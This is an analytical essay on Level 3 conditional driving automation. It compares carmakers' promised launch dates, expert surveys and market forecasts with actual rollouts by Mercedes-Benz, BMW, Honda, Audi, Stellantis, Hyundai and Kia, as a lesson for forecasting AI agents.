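# Level 3 driving automation: what was forecast, what was rolled out, and what that teaches about forecasting AI agents

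## What Level 3 means and what counts as its arrival

In Level 3 driving automation, also called conditional driving automation, a car does all the driving under set conditions. The person behind the wheel may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals. Level 3 is part of a six-level scale, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a person could drive). SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, first issued the scale in January 2014, and it has since become the common international reference.

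From about 2014 carmakers, consultants and expert panels predicted that Level 3 cars would be on sale by 2018 to 2020 and common by 2025. The first ones reached the public in 2021, in tiny numbers and under tight restrictions. In May 2026 the German parliament's research service found no significant rollout in Germany (Deutscher Bundestag, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026). Mercedes-Benz and BMW had announced early that year that they would drop the feature, citing high costs and weak demand. Rule-making still continued. The first global technical regulation on automated driving was approved in June (China Daily, *Automated driving global code greenlit*, 2026), and by September China had published its first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026).

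The gap between forecast and outcome interests people who forecast AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. A Level 3 car is an early mass-market example of a machine that works alone for stretches with a person as backup, and that needs a public authority's permission before it can do so.

### One traffic jam at three levels

SAE's scale is based on who does each part of driving: steering, speed control, and watching the road and reacting to it. The fallback is a separate part, the response when the system fails or reaches the edge of its operating domain. The operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic in which a system may drive (the standard calls this the operational design domain).

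Picture a motorway jam with a crash some way ahead, where police are waving cars towards an exit. Three cars sit in the queue.

The first has a Level 2 system. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of "traffic jam assist", which combines adaptive cruise control and lane centring. The car steers, brakes and creeps forward. The driver may have both feet off the pedals but still has to watch everything, because a Level 2 system can miss objects altogether and isn't required to warn the driver when it does. The driver sees the police and steers for the exit.

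SAE International's (2021) chart for general readers gives "traffic jam chauffeur" as the example of a Level 3 feature, and at Level 3 its heading changes from "You are driving" to "You are not driving". In a car with such a feature, the system watches the road while the driver reads. When police reroute traffic, this system can't handle the situation, so it issues a takeover request, which tells the driver to resume control within a set time. The driver puts the book down and drives to the exit.

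The third car has a Level 4 system, and the person in the driver's seat has fallen asleep. The system may alert that person near the edge of its operating domain, but if the person doesn't respond, it has to bring the car to a safe stop.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, at all times | The system | The system |
| Who is the backup | The driver, at any moment and without warning | The driver, after a takeover request or an obvious breakdown | The system |
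| Who is responsible (German law) | The driver and the car's registered keeper | The keeper; the driver too if at fault, for example by taking over late | The keeper; a remote supervisor if negligent |

The last row depends on a particular country's law, because SAE describes its levels as "technical rather than legal". According to the Deutscher Bundestag paper, the registered keeper in Germany is liable for damage at every level, whether or not anybody made a mistake, and victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The driver's position does change. The law ordinarily presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. At Level 3 the driver has a statutory right to turn away from the traffic, so watching a film is not in itself a fault. Ignoring a takeover request is a fault, and so is continuing to use the system when the conditions for using it have plainly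 lapsed. To help settle such disputes, the car must record its position, when the system was on, and any takeover requests. At Level 4 German law replaces the driver with a "technical supervisor", a person outside the car who can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre. The researchers regard the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers as the largest open question in liability.

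Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do and what it tells the user, so the level cannot be found by measuring the car. A system that handles a whole commute without correction remains Level 2 for as long as its maker requires the driver to supervise it. Carmakers often market such systems as "Level 2+", although the standard rules out fractional levels. Level 3 therefore arrives only when a manufacturer is willing to tell customers that they may look away, which is a commercial and legal commitment as well as an engineering one. The level numbers also do not imply an order of deployment, so forecasters who expected Level 3 to come after Level 2 and before Level 4 were adding their own assumption.

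### A Level 3 session, step by step

A driver using Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system Mercedes-Benz offered on its S-Class and EQS saloons, starts in manual control, because a motorway Level 3 system covers only part of a trip, and then joins a road that qualifies. In Europe and elsewhere, UN Regulation 157, the United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, sets the outer limits. It allows activation only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

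The operating domain of an actual product is usually narrower. The version of Drive Pilot that German authorities approved in December 2024 could run at up to 95 km/h in flowing traffic, under certain conditions, anywhere on the country's 13,191 km of Autobahn, as Mercedes-Benz announced in *Approved* (2024). The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023) set tighter limits, allowing the system only on designated highways, in daylight and at no more than 40 mph. Its permit excluded construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads, and owners had to watch an instructional video before Mercedes-Benz would activate the feature.

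Once the conditions hold, the driver switches on the system, which must not engage outside its operating domain. The driver then becomes what SAE calls a "fallback-ready user", who has stopped driving but must stay able to start again.

At Level 3, the driver can look away from the road. Mercedes-Benz listed television, streamed films, newspapers and office work among the permitted activities. Sleeping is not allowed, because a sleeping driver cannot respond to a signal. SAE International distinguishes being ready to respond from monitoring with the example of a fire alarm, which people notice without listening for it. The driver must also respond to some failures without an alert, such as a burst front tyre that pulls the car hard to the left, but is not expected to notice glass falling out of a side mirror.

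The system may issue a takeover request because the jam has cleared and traffic is moving faster than the system allows, because lane markings have been hidden for longer than the car can manage by following its map and the vehicle ahead, or because a radar sensor has failed. It keeps driving while its prompts become more urgent. SAE's definition requires only that it continue for "at least several seconds". Under Regulation 157, the driver has about ten seconds before the car starts to stop itself. At 95 km/h, the car would travel about 264 metres in that time.

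In most cases, the driver presumably takes the wheel and the session ends. If the driver does nothing, perhaps because of a sudden illness, Drive Pilot brakes to a controlled standstill with its hazard lights on. This resembles Level 4, but a Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stopped condition whenever one is needed. A Level 3 car may be able to park itself safely on an empty hard shoulder but have to stop in its lane where there is none. Stopping in a live motorway lane is a last resort, so the Level 3 design still relies on a driver who may have legally spent the past half hour doing something else.

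### Older scales and older words

Early forecasts did not always use SAE's definition of Level 3. In 2013 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published its own scale, from Level 0 to Level 4, in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. Level 3 was "Limited Self-Driving Automation", in which the driver hands over all safety-critical functions under certain conditions and remains available for occasional control, with a comfortable transition time. This is close to SAE's Level 3, but Level 4 on NHTSA's scale required the vehicle to drive for an entire trip, with no driver available at any point.

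NHTSA's 2013 scale had no obvious place for a system that drives itself on the motorway, stops safely without help, and hands control back to the driver at the exit. SAE calls this Level 4, but on the 2013 scale it fell short of Level 4 and was closest to Level 3. The US Department of Transportation's press release gave the Google car, then a prototype with a person ready at the wheel, as an example of NHTSA's Level 3. A forecast from those years that "Level 3" was close could therefore refer to something much more ambitious than a traffic jam feature, and a forecast of "Level 4" could refer to something stricter than SAE's Level 4.

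SAE's scale was new, and its wording has changed since. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) gave detailed definitions for only the top three levels. The short description of Level 3 in the newest edition, SAE International's revised *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2026), says that the system drives within set limits and that a person has to drive once the car gives an alert or plainly malfunctions.

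German terminology can also mislead. Germany's 2017 traffic law uses the phrase "highly or fully automated" driving, and both terms together cover only SAE Level 3, whereas SAE calls Level 4 "high driving automation". A German executive who promised highly automated cars by 2020 may have meant Level 3, while an English-speaking reader could easily have understood Level 4. In early 2026 the government proposed replacing the German wording with "automated driving".

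### Five milestones

Even when two people agree on what Level 3 is, they can disagree about whether it has arrived. Forecasts tend to run together five different events:

- Announced: a company names a date, a model or a planned system.
- Approved: a public authority permits it. In Europe this usually means type approval, a certificate that a vehicle model or system meets the rules before anyone sells it. California issues a deployment permit instead.
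- On sale: a customer can order the feature and use it on a public road.
- Bought in volume: enough people pay for it to matter. Here the useful figure is the take rate, the share of buyers offered an option who choose it.
- Used often: owners switch it on for a substantial part of their driving.

Suppose someone had forecast in 2019 that "Level 3 at everyday motorway speeds will reach Germany by the end of 2025". On 17 December 2024, Mercedes-Benz announced approval for its 95 km/h version, with sales planned for early 2025 at prices from 5,950 euros. If "reach Germany" meant approval, the forecast came true about a year before the deadline, and the planned start of sales was also before the deadline. If it meant that a noticeable share of drivers would have the feature, the forecast failed.

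It is easy to underestimate the distance between the last two milestones, as some invented figures show. Suppose a carmaker sells 50,000 cars in the model lines that offer Level 3, and 4 per cent of buyers choose it, which puts the system in 2,000 cars. If each car is driven 400 hours a year, a tenth of that time falls inside the operating domain, and the owner switches the system on for half of the qualifying time, each equipped car spends 20 hours a year in Level 3. Across all 50,000 cars, the share of driving time spent in Level 3 is 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.2 per cent. Doubling the share of buyers who choose the system would raise that to only 0.4 per cent. An operating domain that excludes night, rain and speeds above 40 mph limits use however many people buy the option, and it probably reduces the number of buyers too.

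The choice of milestone also affects what a forecaster can learn from the past. It changes the base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable earlier cases and is the starting point for a forecast. For example, if 12 of 20 dated promises of Level 3 led to an approval on time and 3 led to sales in volume, the base rate would be 60 per cent for approval and 15 per cent for volume sales. The choice also affects calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. A panel that gave each of those 20 promises a 60 per cent chance of "arrival" would be perfectly calibrated if arrival meant approval, but very overconfident if it meant volume sales.

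## Launch dates that carmakers announced

To find out how often promises of Level 3 came true, a forecaster has to start from the announcements. A list of cars that went on sale would be easier to compile, but it would omit the promises that failed, which outnumber those that succeeded.

The table gives the first dated promise for each of seven products. A promise counts if the company named a date and described a car that fits the definition of Level 3, even if it didn't use the term. A feature counts as delivered once it was on sale or available to lease. The slip is the time between the date first promised and the date delivered. If a company named only a year, the slip runs from the last day of that year, which favours the company. "Never" marks a product that the company dropped or postponed without a new date.

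| Company | Date of promise | Product | Date promised | Date delivered | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler (Mercedes-Benz) | September 2013 | Motorway and traffic-jam driving | By 2020 | May 2022, jams only | 17 months |
| BMW | July 2016 | iNEXT, sold as the iX | 2021 | Not in the iX; 7 Series from March 2024 | 26 months, in another model |
| Honda | June 2017 | Driving in motorway congestion | 2020 | March 2021 | 2 months |
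| Audi | July 2017 | Traffic Jam Pilot in the A8 | From 2018 | None | Never |
| Stellantis | December 2021 | STLA AutoDrive | 2024 | None | Never |
| Hyundai | July 2022 | Highway Driving Pilot in the Genesis G90 | End of 2022 | None | Never |
| Kia | July 2022 | Highway Driving Pilot in the EV9 | First half of 2023 | None | Never |

None of the seven products launched on time. Three companies eventually sold a Level 3 car, on average 15 months late, and the other four products never reached a customer. Someone who looked only at the three that launched would probably add a year or so to the next announced date and underestimate the risk that the product never launches.

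### Audi's Traffic Jam Pilot

Audi unveiled the fourth-generation A8, its flagship saloon, in Barcelona on 11 July 2017. In its press release, Audi (2017) described the A8 as the first production car in the world developed for highly automated driving. It promised to put several "piloted" functions into production gradually from 2018, including Traffic Jam Pilot, its Level 3 system.

According to the trade publication Just Auto, Audi intended the system to work in nose-to-tail traffic at up to 60 km/h, on motorways with a physical barrier between the two directions. The driver would press a button on the centre console and let go of the wheel. The car would then pull away, steer and brake in its lane, and handle vehicles cutting in close ahead. A camera would follow the driver's head and eyes, and the car would ask the driver to take over if their eyes stayed closed or the jam cleared. The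 request had three stages, from lights and sounds up to emergency braking, and if the driver ignored them all, the car would stop in its lane.

Audi made the launch in each country depend on that country's law. Germany had passed a law allowing drivers to hand control to an automated system, according to Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020). But Audi also needed type approval for the system itself, and Europe had no procedure for granting it.

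Audi gave up on Level 3 for the A8 in April 2020. Hans-Joachim Rothenpieler, its head of technical development, told Automotive News Europe (*Audi quits bid to give A8 Level 3 autonomy*, 2020) that regulators in Geneva had still not agreed on an approval process for even the most basic Level 3 system. He said too little time remained to make the system compliant because the A8 was already well into its model life, with a facelift due in 2021. In a statement to Autovista24 two weeks later, Audi added commercial reasons: its forecast installation rate (in effect, the take rate), expected demand in each country, and development costs.

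These reasons compound one another. A Level 3 option needs redundant steering and braking, long testing and its own approval, and the maker has to recover the cost from buyers who choose the option before the model is replaced. Each year without an approval route left the maker one year less to sell it.

Liability may have been another reason. Motor Authority relayed a report that company lawyers had warned Audi's executives about drivers misusing the system, and that Audi would be liable for a crash that happened while the system was on. This account is second-hand, and Audi did not include liability among the reasons it gave Autovista24, so this reason deserves less weight than the others. It is still plausible, because liability is the main thing that changes for a manufacturer between Level 2 and Level 3.

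Rothenpieler also said that nobody could get such a function approved in a production car anywhere in the world. That was slightly out of date by then, because Japan had brought Level 3 equipment under its vehicle safety standards on 1 April 2020, and Honda announced its own approval that November (Honda, 2020). Sales in Japan alone presumably could not have paid for an A8 option. If so, the lack of European rules hurt Audi mainly by reducing the number of cars it could sell with the option, and the missing approval route and the shortage of buyers were partly the same problem.

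By July 2021, Audi had postponed automated driving to 2025 and expected to offer it only in a new model called Artemis, according to *Tired of traffic jams?* (Hetzner, 2021). At the end of 2025, Mercedes-Benz and BMW were still the only German brands to have sold Level 3.

### BMW, from the iX to the 7 Series

BMW originally promised much more than Level 3. In July 2016 it joined the chip maker Intel and the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye in a plan to bring highly and fully automated driving into series production by 2021. The iNEXT model was to be the basis for automated motorway driving and for fleets of fully autonomous ride-sharing cars in cities (Electric Cars Report, 2016). At the CES technology fair in January 2017, BMW said the iNEXT, still due in 2021, would be its first Level 3 series-production car (Motor1, *BMW Details Plan For Fully Automated Driving By 2021*). In a later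 release, BMW said Level 3 would be optional and would work on motorways at up to 130 km/h (Automotive World, *The new BMW Group High Performance D3 platform*).

The iNEXT went on sale in 2021 as the iX, without Level 3. Frank Weber, BMW's head of research and development, explained why in Top Gear's *Why the BMW iX isn't ready for level 3 autonomous driving* (2021). To get type approval, he said, BMW needed a vehicle with 700 million kilometres of testing and proof that it was at least as safe as a human driver. The earlier release had mentioned collecting about 5 million kilometres of real driving. The two figures probably aren't directly comparable, because the larger one seems to include simulation, but the task had clearly turned out to be very large.

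Weber also mentioned that Level 3 had to compete with steadily improving Level 2+ systems and that EU rules then capped it at 60 km/h. In July 2021 Hetzner reported that BMW had postponed Level 3 in the iX to an unspecified date in the medium term, citing safety concerns.

BMW continued to announce launch dates. Weber told Top Gear in June 2021 that BMW would launch Level 3 "next year". By November, BMW planned to introduce the system in the next 7 Series, due in 2022, and then offer it for the iX as an optional software update, according to Electric Vehicle Web. Weber also predicted that no other company would launch a Level 3 car in the next few years. BMWBlog noted that Mercedes-Benz then announced one for the first half of 2022. In July 2023, BMW's China operation said the company intended to release its system globally by the end of that year, according to TechNode's *BMW initiates development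 of L3 autonomous driving in China* (2023).

Customers could order Personal Pilot L3, a 6,000-euro option for the 7 Series, from December 2023, and BMW fitted it from March 2024. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* limits sales of the option to Germany and excludes two electric versions of the car. The system worked in the dark, which BMW presented as a first, but only up to 60 km/h, less than half the speed announced for the iNEXT. The 26-month delay understates how far BMW fell short of its announcement, because the company delivered a more limited system in a different car.

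### Honda and Mercedes-Benz

Honda came closest to its date. In a speech in June 2017, its chief executive, Takahiro Hachigo, said that the company would achieve automated driving on highways in 2020, including a function that would free the driver from monitoring the surroundings in congestion (summarised in Honda, 2017). *Honda aims for deadline of 2025 for self driving cars* described this as a plan for Level 3 by 2020. Hachigo also gave a date of around 2025 for the "technological establishment" of Level 4 for private cars, but that phrase is too vague to judge whether Honda met the date.

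Japan's transport ministry approved Honda's system, also called Traffic Jam Pilot, on 11 November 2020. Honda announced that it planned to sell the system in the Legend saloon by 31 March 2021, and leasing began that month. Japan had changed its law at about the same pace as Honda developed the car. Parliament amended the Road Vehicle Act in 2019, and the amendment took effect in April 2020, along with safety standards for Level 3 equipment. Honda had also made a modest promise, limited to driving in traffic jams, and it built only 100 cars.

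How far Mercedes-Benz slipped depends on which of its promises is counted. In September 2013 Thomas Weber, then head of development at its parent company Daimler, said that Daimler would be the first to launch autonomous functions in production cars, and would do so within the decade. He described "highly automated driving", in which the car handles motorway cruising and traffic jams while the driver relaxes, and the driver takes back control in harder situations. TimesLIVE's *Daimler to wheel out self-drive car by 2020* (2013) also reports that he cautioned that automation would come in stages and that it was hard to say exactly when drivers would become passengers. Experts at the time thought the full transition would take 10 to 15 years.

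Seven years later, when Mercedes-Benz presented a new S-Class, its director of driver assistance, Michael Hafner, planned to launch Level 3 in the second half of 2021. He said in The Detroit Bureau that it would cover 90 per cent of German motorways at launch, though German rules then limited it to 60 km/h. DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design* reported that the authorities approved the system, Drive Pilot, in December 2021. Mercedes-Benz moved the launch to the first half of 2022, and customers could order the system from 17 May 2022, according to Automotive World's *Conditionally automated driving*.

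Drive Pilot launched four and a half months after Hafner's date and 17 months after Thomas Weber's, and at first it worked only in traffic jams. The 95 km/h version, which begins to resemble the motorway cruising Weber described, went on sale in early 2025 at the earliest, more than four years after the end of 2020.

The table leaves out Nissan because its stated aim did not specify whether a driver would have to stand by. Automotive World's *Daimler takes on Nissan in race to autonomous driving* reported that in 2013 Nissan aimed to release its first commercially viable autonomous cars by 2020. Including Nissan would add another missed date. In June 2021, Top Gear listed it among the carmakers that had promised autonomous driving by then and had nothing for sale.

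### Promises shelved or postponed

In December 2021, Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat, Jeep and other brands, presented a software strategy that included STLA AutoDrive. Stellantis (2021) said AutoDrive would offer Level 2, Level 2+ and Level 3 on platforms launching in 2024. Drive Tesla Canada's *Stellantis to launch Level 3 self-driving system in 2024* quotes Joachim Langenwalter, the company's head of artificial intelligence, software and hardware, as saying that the first Level 3 solution "will come in 2024" and that the rest of the range would follow.

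Stellantis missed its 2024 launch date. In February 2025 Stellantis (2025) declared the system ready for deployment at up to 60 km/h, at night and in difficult weather, with the potential to reach 95 km/h. Six months later Reuters' *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025) cited three people familiar with the matter, who said that the company had shelved the programme because of high costs, technological challenges and doubts about consumer appetite. Stellantis confirmed that it had never launched the system. Its spokesperson blamed limited demand and insisted that the technology was available and ready, but did not say that the company had cancelled it. The two accounts differ on whether technical problems contributed to the decision, but in both, "ready for deployment" was a poor guide to whether anybody would be able to buy the product.

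The Korean launch dates changed more often. In July 2022 Hyundai Motor Group planned to put its Highway Driving Pilot into the Genesis G90 saloon by the end of the year and into the Kia EV9, an electric SUV, in the first half of 2023. KED Global's *Hyundai, Kia to launch Level 3 self-driving Genesis G90, EV9 in 2023* gave the top speed as 80 km/h. In November 2022 the group moved the G90 to the first half of 2023 to allow more road testing (Seo, *'Autonomous Driving Level 3' Genesis G90 Launch Delayed*). Two months later the group's executive chair, Euisun Chung, still promised a Level 3 launch on Korean highways in 2023 (Hope, 2023, *Kia Launching Self-Driving Electric SUV in 2023*).

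The updated G90 came out in March 2023 without the feature. Kia launched the EV9 in June and promised a Level 3 version within the year, but then removed the 7.5 million won option from the catalogue. Asia Economy's *Shepherd Hyundai-Kia?* attributed the delay partly to the group's ambition to build the world's first 80 km/h Level 3 car, with some use at night and in rain. An industry insider quoted there said that a narrow operating domain makes the option hard to sell, a wider one runs into technical limits, and a rushed launch risks lawsuits and recalls.

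By January 2024, both launches had been postponed with no new date. Kia's chief executive said checks would continue until the company could be completely sure of drivers' safety (Chea, 2024, *Hyundai postpones self-driving launch as customer complaints mount*). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai hits a pothole on the road to robotaxis* (2025) attributed the repeated retreats to continuing technological limitations.

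### How much an announcement can tell a forecaster

Companies have commercial reasons to name early dates. Daimler wanted to retake first place among premium brands from BMW. Stellantis tied AutoDrive to a target of about 20 billion euros a year in extra revenue by 2030, though the same release included the usual legal warning that forward-looking statements are not guarantees. Hyundai wanted a world first and a better position against Tesla. An optimistic date gets attention when it is announced, while any embarrassment over missing it comes years later, sometimes for a different executive. It seems safest to read a first date as the earliest one the company is willing to defend in public, not as its central estimate.

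Later dates were better in some cases, as a list of the revised promises shows.

| Company | Revised in | New date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 2020 | Second half of 2021 | 4½ months late |
| Honda | November 2020, on approval | By 31 March 2021 | On time |
| BMW | June 2021 | 2022 | 14 months late |
| Mercedes-Benz | December 2021, on approval | First half of 2022 | On time |
| Hyundai (G90) | November 2022 | First half of 2023 | Never |
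| Kia (EV9) | June 2023 | By the end of 2023 | Never |
| BMW | July 2023 | By the end of 2023, worldwide | 2 months late, Germany only |

Honda and Mercedes-Benz set two of these dates after regulators had approved their systems, and met both. Carmakers missed the other five, even though some were only six months away when announced. Two cases are weak evidence, and a company that already has approval needs to forecast only a few months ahead. Still, the pattern suggests that forecasters should update far more on a regulator's decision than on a new date from the company.

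The sample of first promises is also small. If each had an independent 35 per cent chance of being kept on time, all seven would still be missed about one time in twenty, so the record is consistent with an on-time rate anywhere from nearly zero to about a third. Three of the seven systems eventually reached customers, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share is even wider, from about 10 to 82 per cent.

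The promises were also not independent, so the true uncertainty is wider than those figures imply. Audi, BMW and Mercedes-Benz were all waiting for the same international rule, UN Regulation 157, and Hyundai and Kia belong to one group and planned to use the same system.

The selection also leaves out Chinese carmakers and carmakers that never named a date. In March 2025, S&P Global (2025) thought that Li Auto's Level 3 system would probably be ready for release later that year. It also reported that BYD, which then had a test licence but no Level 3 in production cars, aimed to extend its Level 3 capabilities through software updates by 2025. Including the omitted companies could raise or lower the rates.

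### Targets still outstanding

General Motors has made the most specific of the open promises. In October 2025 it announced that it would bring eyes-off driving to market in 2028, first on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large electric SUV (GM, 2025). By July 2026 it was describing a launch on highways, subject to what each US state permits (Jennings, 2026, *GM plans to bring eyes-off driving to the Escalade IQ in 2028*). In October 2026 it extended the plan to full-size petrol SUVs and light-duty pickups, with crossovers to follow. The big pickups and SUVs are GM's best-selling and most profitable vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets ‘Eyes-Off’ Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026). GM gave no date for this wider rollout (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

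Only the first part of that plan can be scored. A workable test is whether, by 31 December 2028, a private owner of an Escalade IQ can legally use the feature on a public highway in at least one state. The test specifies the calendar year because American carmakers often sell a model year's cars in the year before, so "2028" could mean the calendar year or the model year.

Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, said in *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026) that "a whole group of companies" is, like GM, aiming for 2028 for highway-speed systems. He said these systems are attractive because drivers will pay more readily for a feature that gives them time back. Executives at Daimler made the same argument in 2021. If these 2028 launches slip together, a forecaster should count them as closer to one miss than to several.

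Volkswagen appears to be aiming for a 2027 launch in China. In October 2026 it obtained permission to run Level 3 trials on real roads in Hefei (Vimal, 2026, *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China*). Permission to test comes before the approvals that Honda and Mercedes-Benz already held when they set the launch dates they met.

Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its 2026 S-Class but is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h, a speed it aims to reach by the end of the decade. According to WardsAuto, the system can use the sensors and central computer of the company's new Level 2++ system, and the main additions would be fully redundant steering, braking and power supply. When Hyundai and Kia expanded their partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA in March 2026, they mentioned only "Level 2 and above" (Hyundai Motor Group, *Hyundai Motor, Kia and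 NVIDIA Expand Strategic Partnership*, 2026). Until they name a year for Level 3, their plan can't be counted in a base rate of how often carmakers meet their announced dates.

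## Expert surveys and market forecasts

Carmakers had commercial reasons to name early dates, so forecasters who didn't sell cars could have been a useful check on them. From 2014 onwards, researchers, consultancies and market analysts published their own forecasts of dates and sales shares, many of them as early as the carmakers' promises. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters interviewed car executives, surveyed automotive engineers and built announced launch plans into their models.

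### A panel that answered three times

In a Delphi survey, a researcher questions a panel of experts, sends them an anonymous summary of the answers, and then asks again, so that panelists can revise their answers in each round. Anonymity should keep a prominent expert from swaying the others, and the repeated rounds let panelists learn from one another without meeting. The result for each question is usually a median date, with half of the answers earlier and half later, and an interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers.

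Steven Underwood ran a three-round expert survey at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, completed in 2014 and reported in *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*. He recruited 23 specialists in robotics, automotive and transport engineering, and 20 of them finished every round. He then put the same questions to more than 200 of the roughly 560 people at a symposium on automated vehicles in San Francisco, and to 157 people at an SAE conference in Detroit.

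Two of his questions are easy to confuse because both describe a car that drives itself on a freeway from entrance to exit. In the driver-backed version, which is close to SAE Level 3, the driver has to take over when the system disengages. In the "fail-safe" version, which is Level 4, the car may ask the driver to take over, but if the driver doesn't respond, it acts by itself, for example by pulling off the road.

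| System | Closest SAE level | Panel: median (middle half) | Symposium: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, driver as backup | 3 | 2018 (2017–2019) | 2019 (2018–2020) |
| Freeway, fail-safe | 4 | 2019 (2018–2022) | 2020 (2018–2024) |
| Freeways and ordinary streets, fail-safe | 4 | 2025 (2024–2028) | 2025 (2024–2030) |
| Whole trip, no driver needed | 5 | 2030 (2025–2035) | 2030 (2027–2035) |

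The panel put only one year between the two freeway systems, which implies that carmakers would remove the need for a human backup almost as soon as they had built a Level 3 system that relied on one. *The road ahead* (2014), the University of Michigan-Dearborn's announcement of the study, concentrated on the fail-safe system. It reported that more than half of the panel expected that system on the market by 2020, so the 2020 date is not the panel's forecast for Level 3.

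The panel expected Level 3 to arrive later on other roads in the United States, in 2023 on rural roads and 2024 in cities. It expected such cars to peak at half of new sales in 2035. These questions used the older NHTSA scale, whose Level 3 is similar to SAE's.

Underwood's wording makes it somewhat unclear which system the panelists were forecasting for 2018. In one passage he writes that the driver-backed freeway system requires the driver to monitor the road at all times, which would make it Level 2. If some panelists read the question that way, the early median partly reflects forecasts of a much easier product.

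The procedure of a Delphi survey can make its forecasts more optimistic. Over the three rounds of Underwood's survey, the number of "never" answers across all the systems fell from nine to one, and the ranges generally narrowed. Underwood interpreted this as growing confidence in the technology, in consumers and in institutions, but panelists may also have moved towards a median they had just seen. He also reworded many questions for the last round, when he switched from NHTSA's levels to SAE's, so some answers may have changed because of the new wording.

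Underwood showed the symposium attendees the panel's answers before they gave their own, so their forecasts aren't an independent check on the panel's. Even so, their medians for both freeway systems were a year later than the panel's. The gap might have been larger if they hadn't seen the panel's answers, but Underwood did not test that.

The narrow ranges also give a misleading impression of confidence. A range of 2017 to 2019 measures how much the panelists disagreed, not how sure each of them was, because Underwood asked them for a year without asking for probabilities. A panelist who answered 2018 may have thought 2028 was quite possible.

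Most of Underwood's respondents were engineers, including 85 per cent of those in Detroit, and they may have known more about sensors than about vehicle approval or insurance. WardsAuto (2014) reported that they regarded legal liability as by far the hardest barrier and did not expect cost or the technology itself to be a significant hurdle. Underwood nevertheless told his Detroit audience that "2020 is the date" for introducing these systems. The respondents had identified liability as a serious obstacle but do not seem to have allowed much time for removing it.

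### What the consultancies forecast

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) made one of the boldest forecasts in *Self-Driving-Vehicle Features Could Represent a $42 Billion Market by 2025* (January 2015). It expected partially self-driving cars with highway and traffic-jam autopilot to be on the road "in large numbers by 2017", city autopilot to follow by 2022, and full self-driving by 2025. BCG thought that, with the right pricing, self-driving cars could make up about 25 per cent of new sales by 2035, with 15 per cent partially autonomous and 10 per cent fully autonomous.

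BCG's "partially self-driving" category is wider than Level 3. Its examples of coming launches included Tesla's hands-free highway driving and General Motors' Super Cruise, both of which drivers have to supervise. Strong sales of such cars could have made the 2017 forecast true even with no Level 3 cars on the road. In April 2015, BCG (2015) repeated the forecast and added dates for individual features. It expected traffic-jam autopilot on dealers' lots by 2017 and highway autopilot with lane changing in 2018. Getting a feature onto dealers' lots is much easier than getting large numbers of cars with it on the road.

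For *Automotive revolution* (2016), the consultancy McKinsey worked with Stanford University and interviewed more than 30 industry experts. It looked further ahead, to 2030. In a "progressive scenario", about 50 per cent of passenger cars sold that year would be "highly autonomous" and about 15 per cent fully autonomous. McKinsey used the NHTSA scale, whose Level 4 is stricter than SAE's, so the 50 per cent probably includes cars that SAE would place at Level 4 as well as Level 3.

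The market analyst Canalys made the most clearly defined forecast. In 2016 it predicted that 15 per cent of new passenger cars sold worldwide in 2025 would have Level 3 or Level 4 capabilities. It estimated that Level 2 cars would make up only 1.3 per cent of sales in 2016. Level 3 and Level 4 cars, which nobody could yet buy, would have to reach more than ten times that share within nine years.

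In May 2017 the research firm Frost & Sullivan (2017) expected Tesla to bring Level 3 to Europe and North America by 2018 through software updates, and Audi, BMW and Mercedes-Benz to follow soon afterwards. This forecast of availability depended heavily on one company. A software update would not have been enough, because Tesla would also have had to tell its drivers they could look away from the road.

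McKinsey revised its figures during the COVID-19 pandemic. In its base scenario, it expected 5 per cent of new private cars in 2030 to have a Level 3 traffic-jam or highway system and another 3 per cent to have a Level 4 highway system. It expected faster progress among premium brands, where 20 to 30 per cent of new cars could have a traffic-jam system at Level 3 or higher by 2025. Since premium brands account for about a tenth of global sales, that would be 2 to 3 per cent of all new cars.

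In January 2023 McKinsey's *Autonomous driving's future* raised the base forecast for 2030 again, putting Level 3 and above at 12 per cent of new passenger cars, up from 8 per cent in the pandemic version. Its "delayed" scenario gave 4 per cent and its "accelerated" one 20 per cent. Mercedes-Benz had begun selling Drive Pilot in May 2022, and a first real product may have made the rest of the industry's plans look more credible.

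| Forecaster | Published | What it counted | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | January 2015 | Partially self-driving cars, including some that need supervision | "Large numbers" by 2017 |
| BCG | April 2015 | Traffic-jam autopilot on sale | 2017 |
| *Automotive revolution* | January 2016 | "Highly autonomous" new cars, progressive scenario | About 50% of sales in 2030 |
| Canalys | 2016 | New cars worldwide with Level 3 or 4 | 15% of sales in 2025 |
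| Frost & Sullivan | May 2017 | Level 3 available in Europe and North America | By 2018 |
| McKinsey | Pandemic period | New private cars with Level 3, base scenario | 5% of sales in 2030 |
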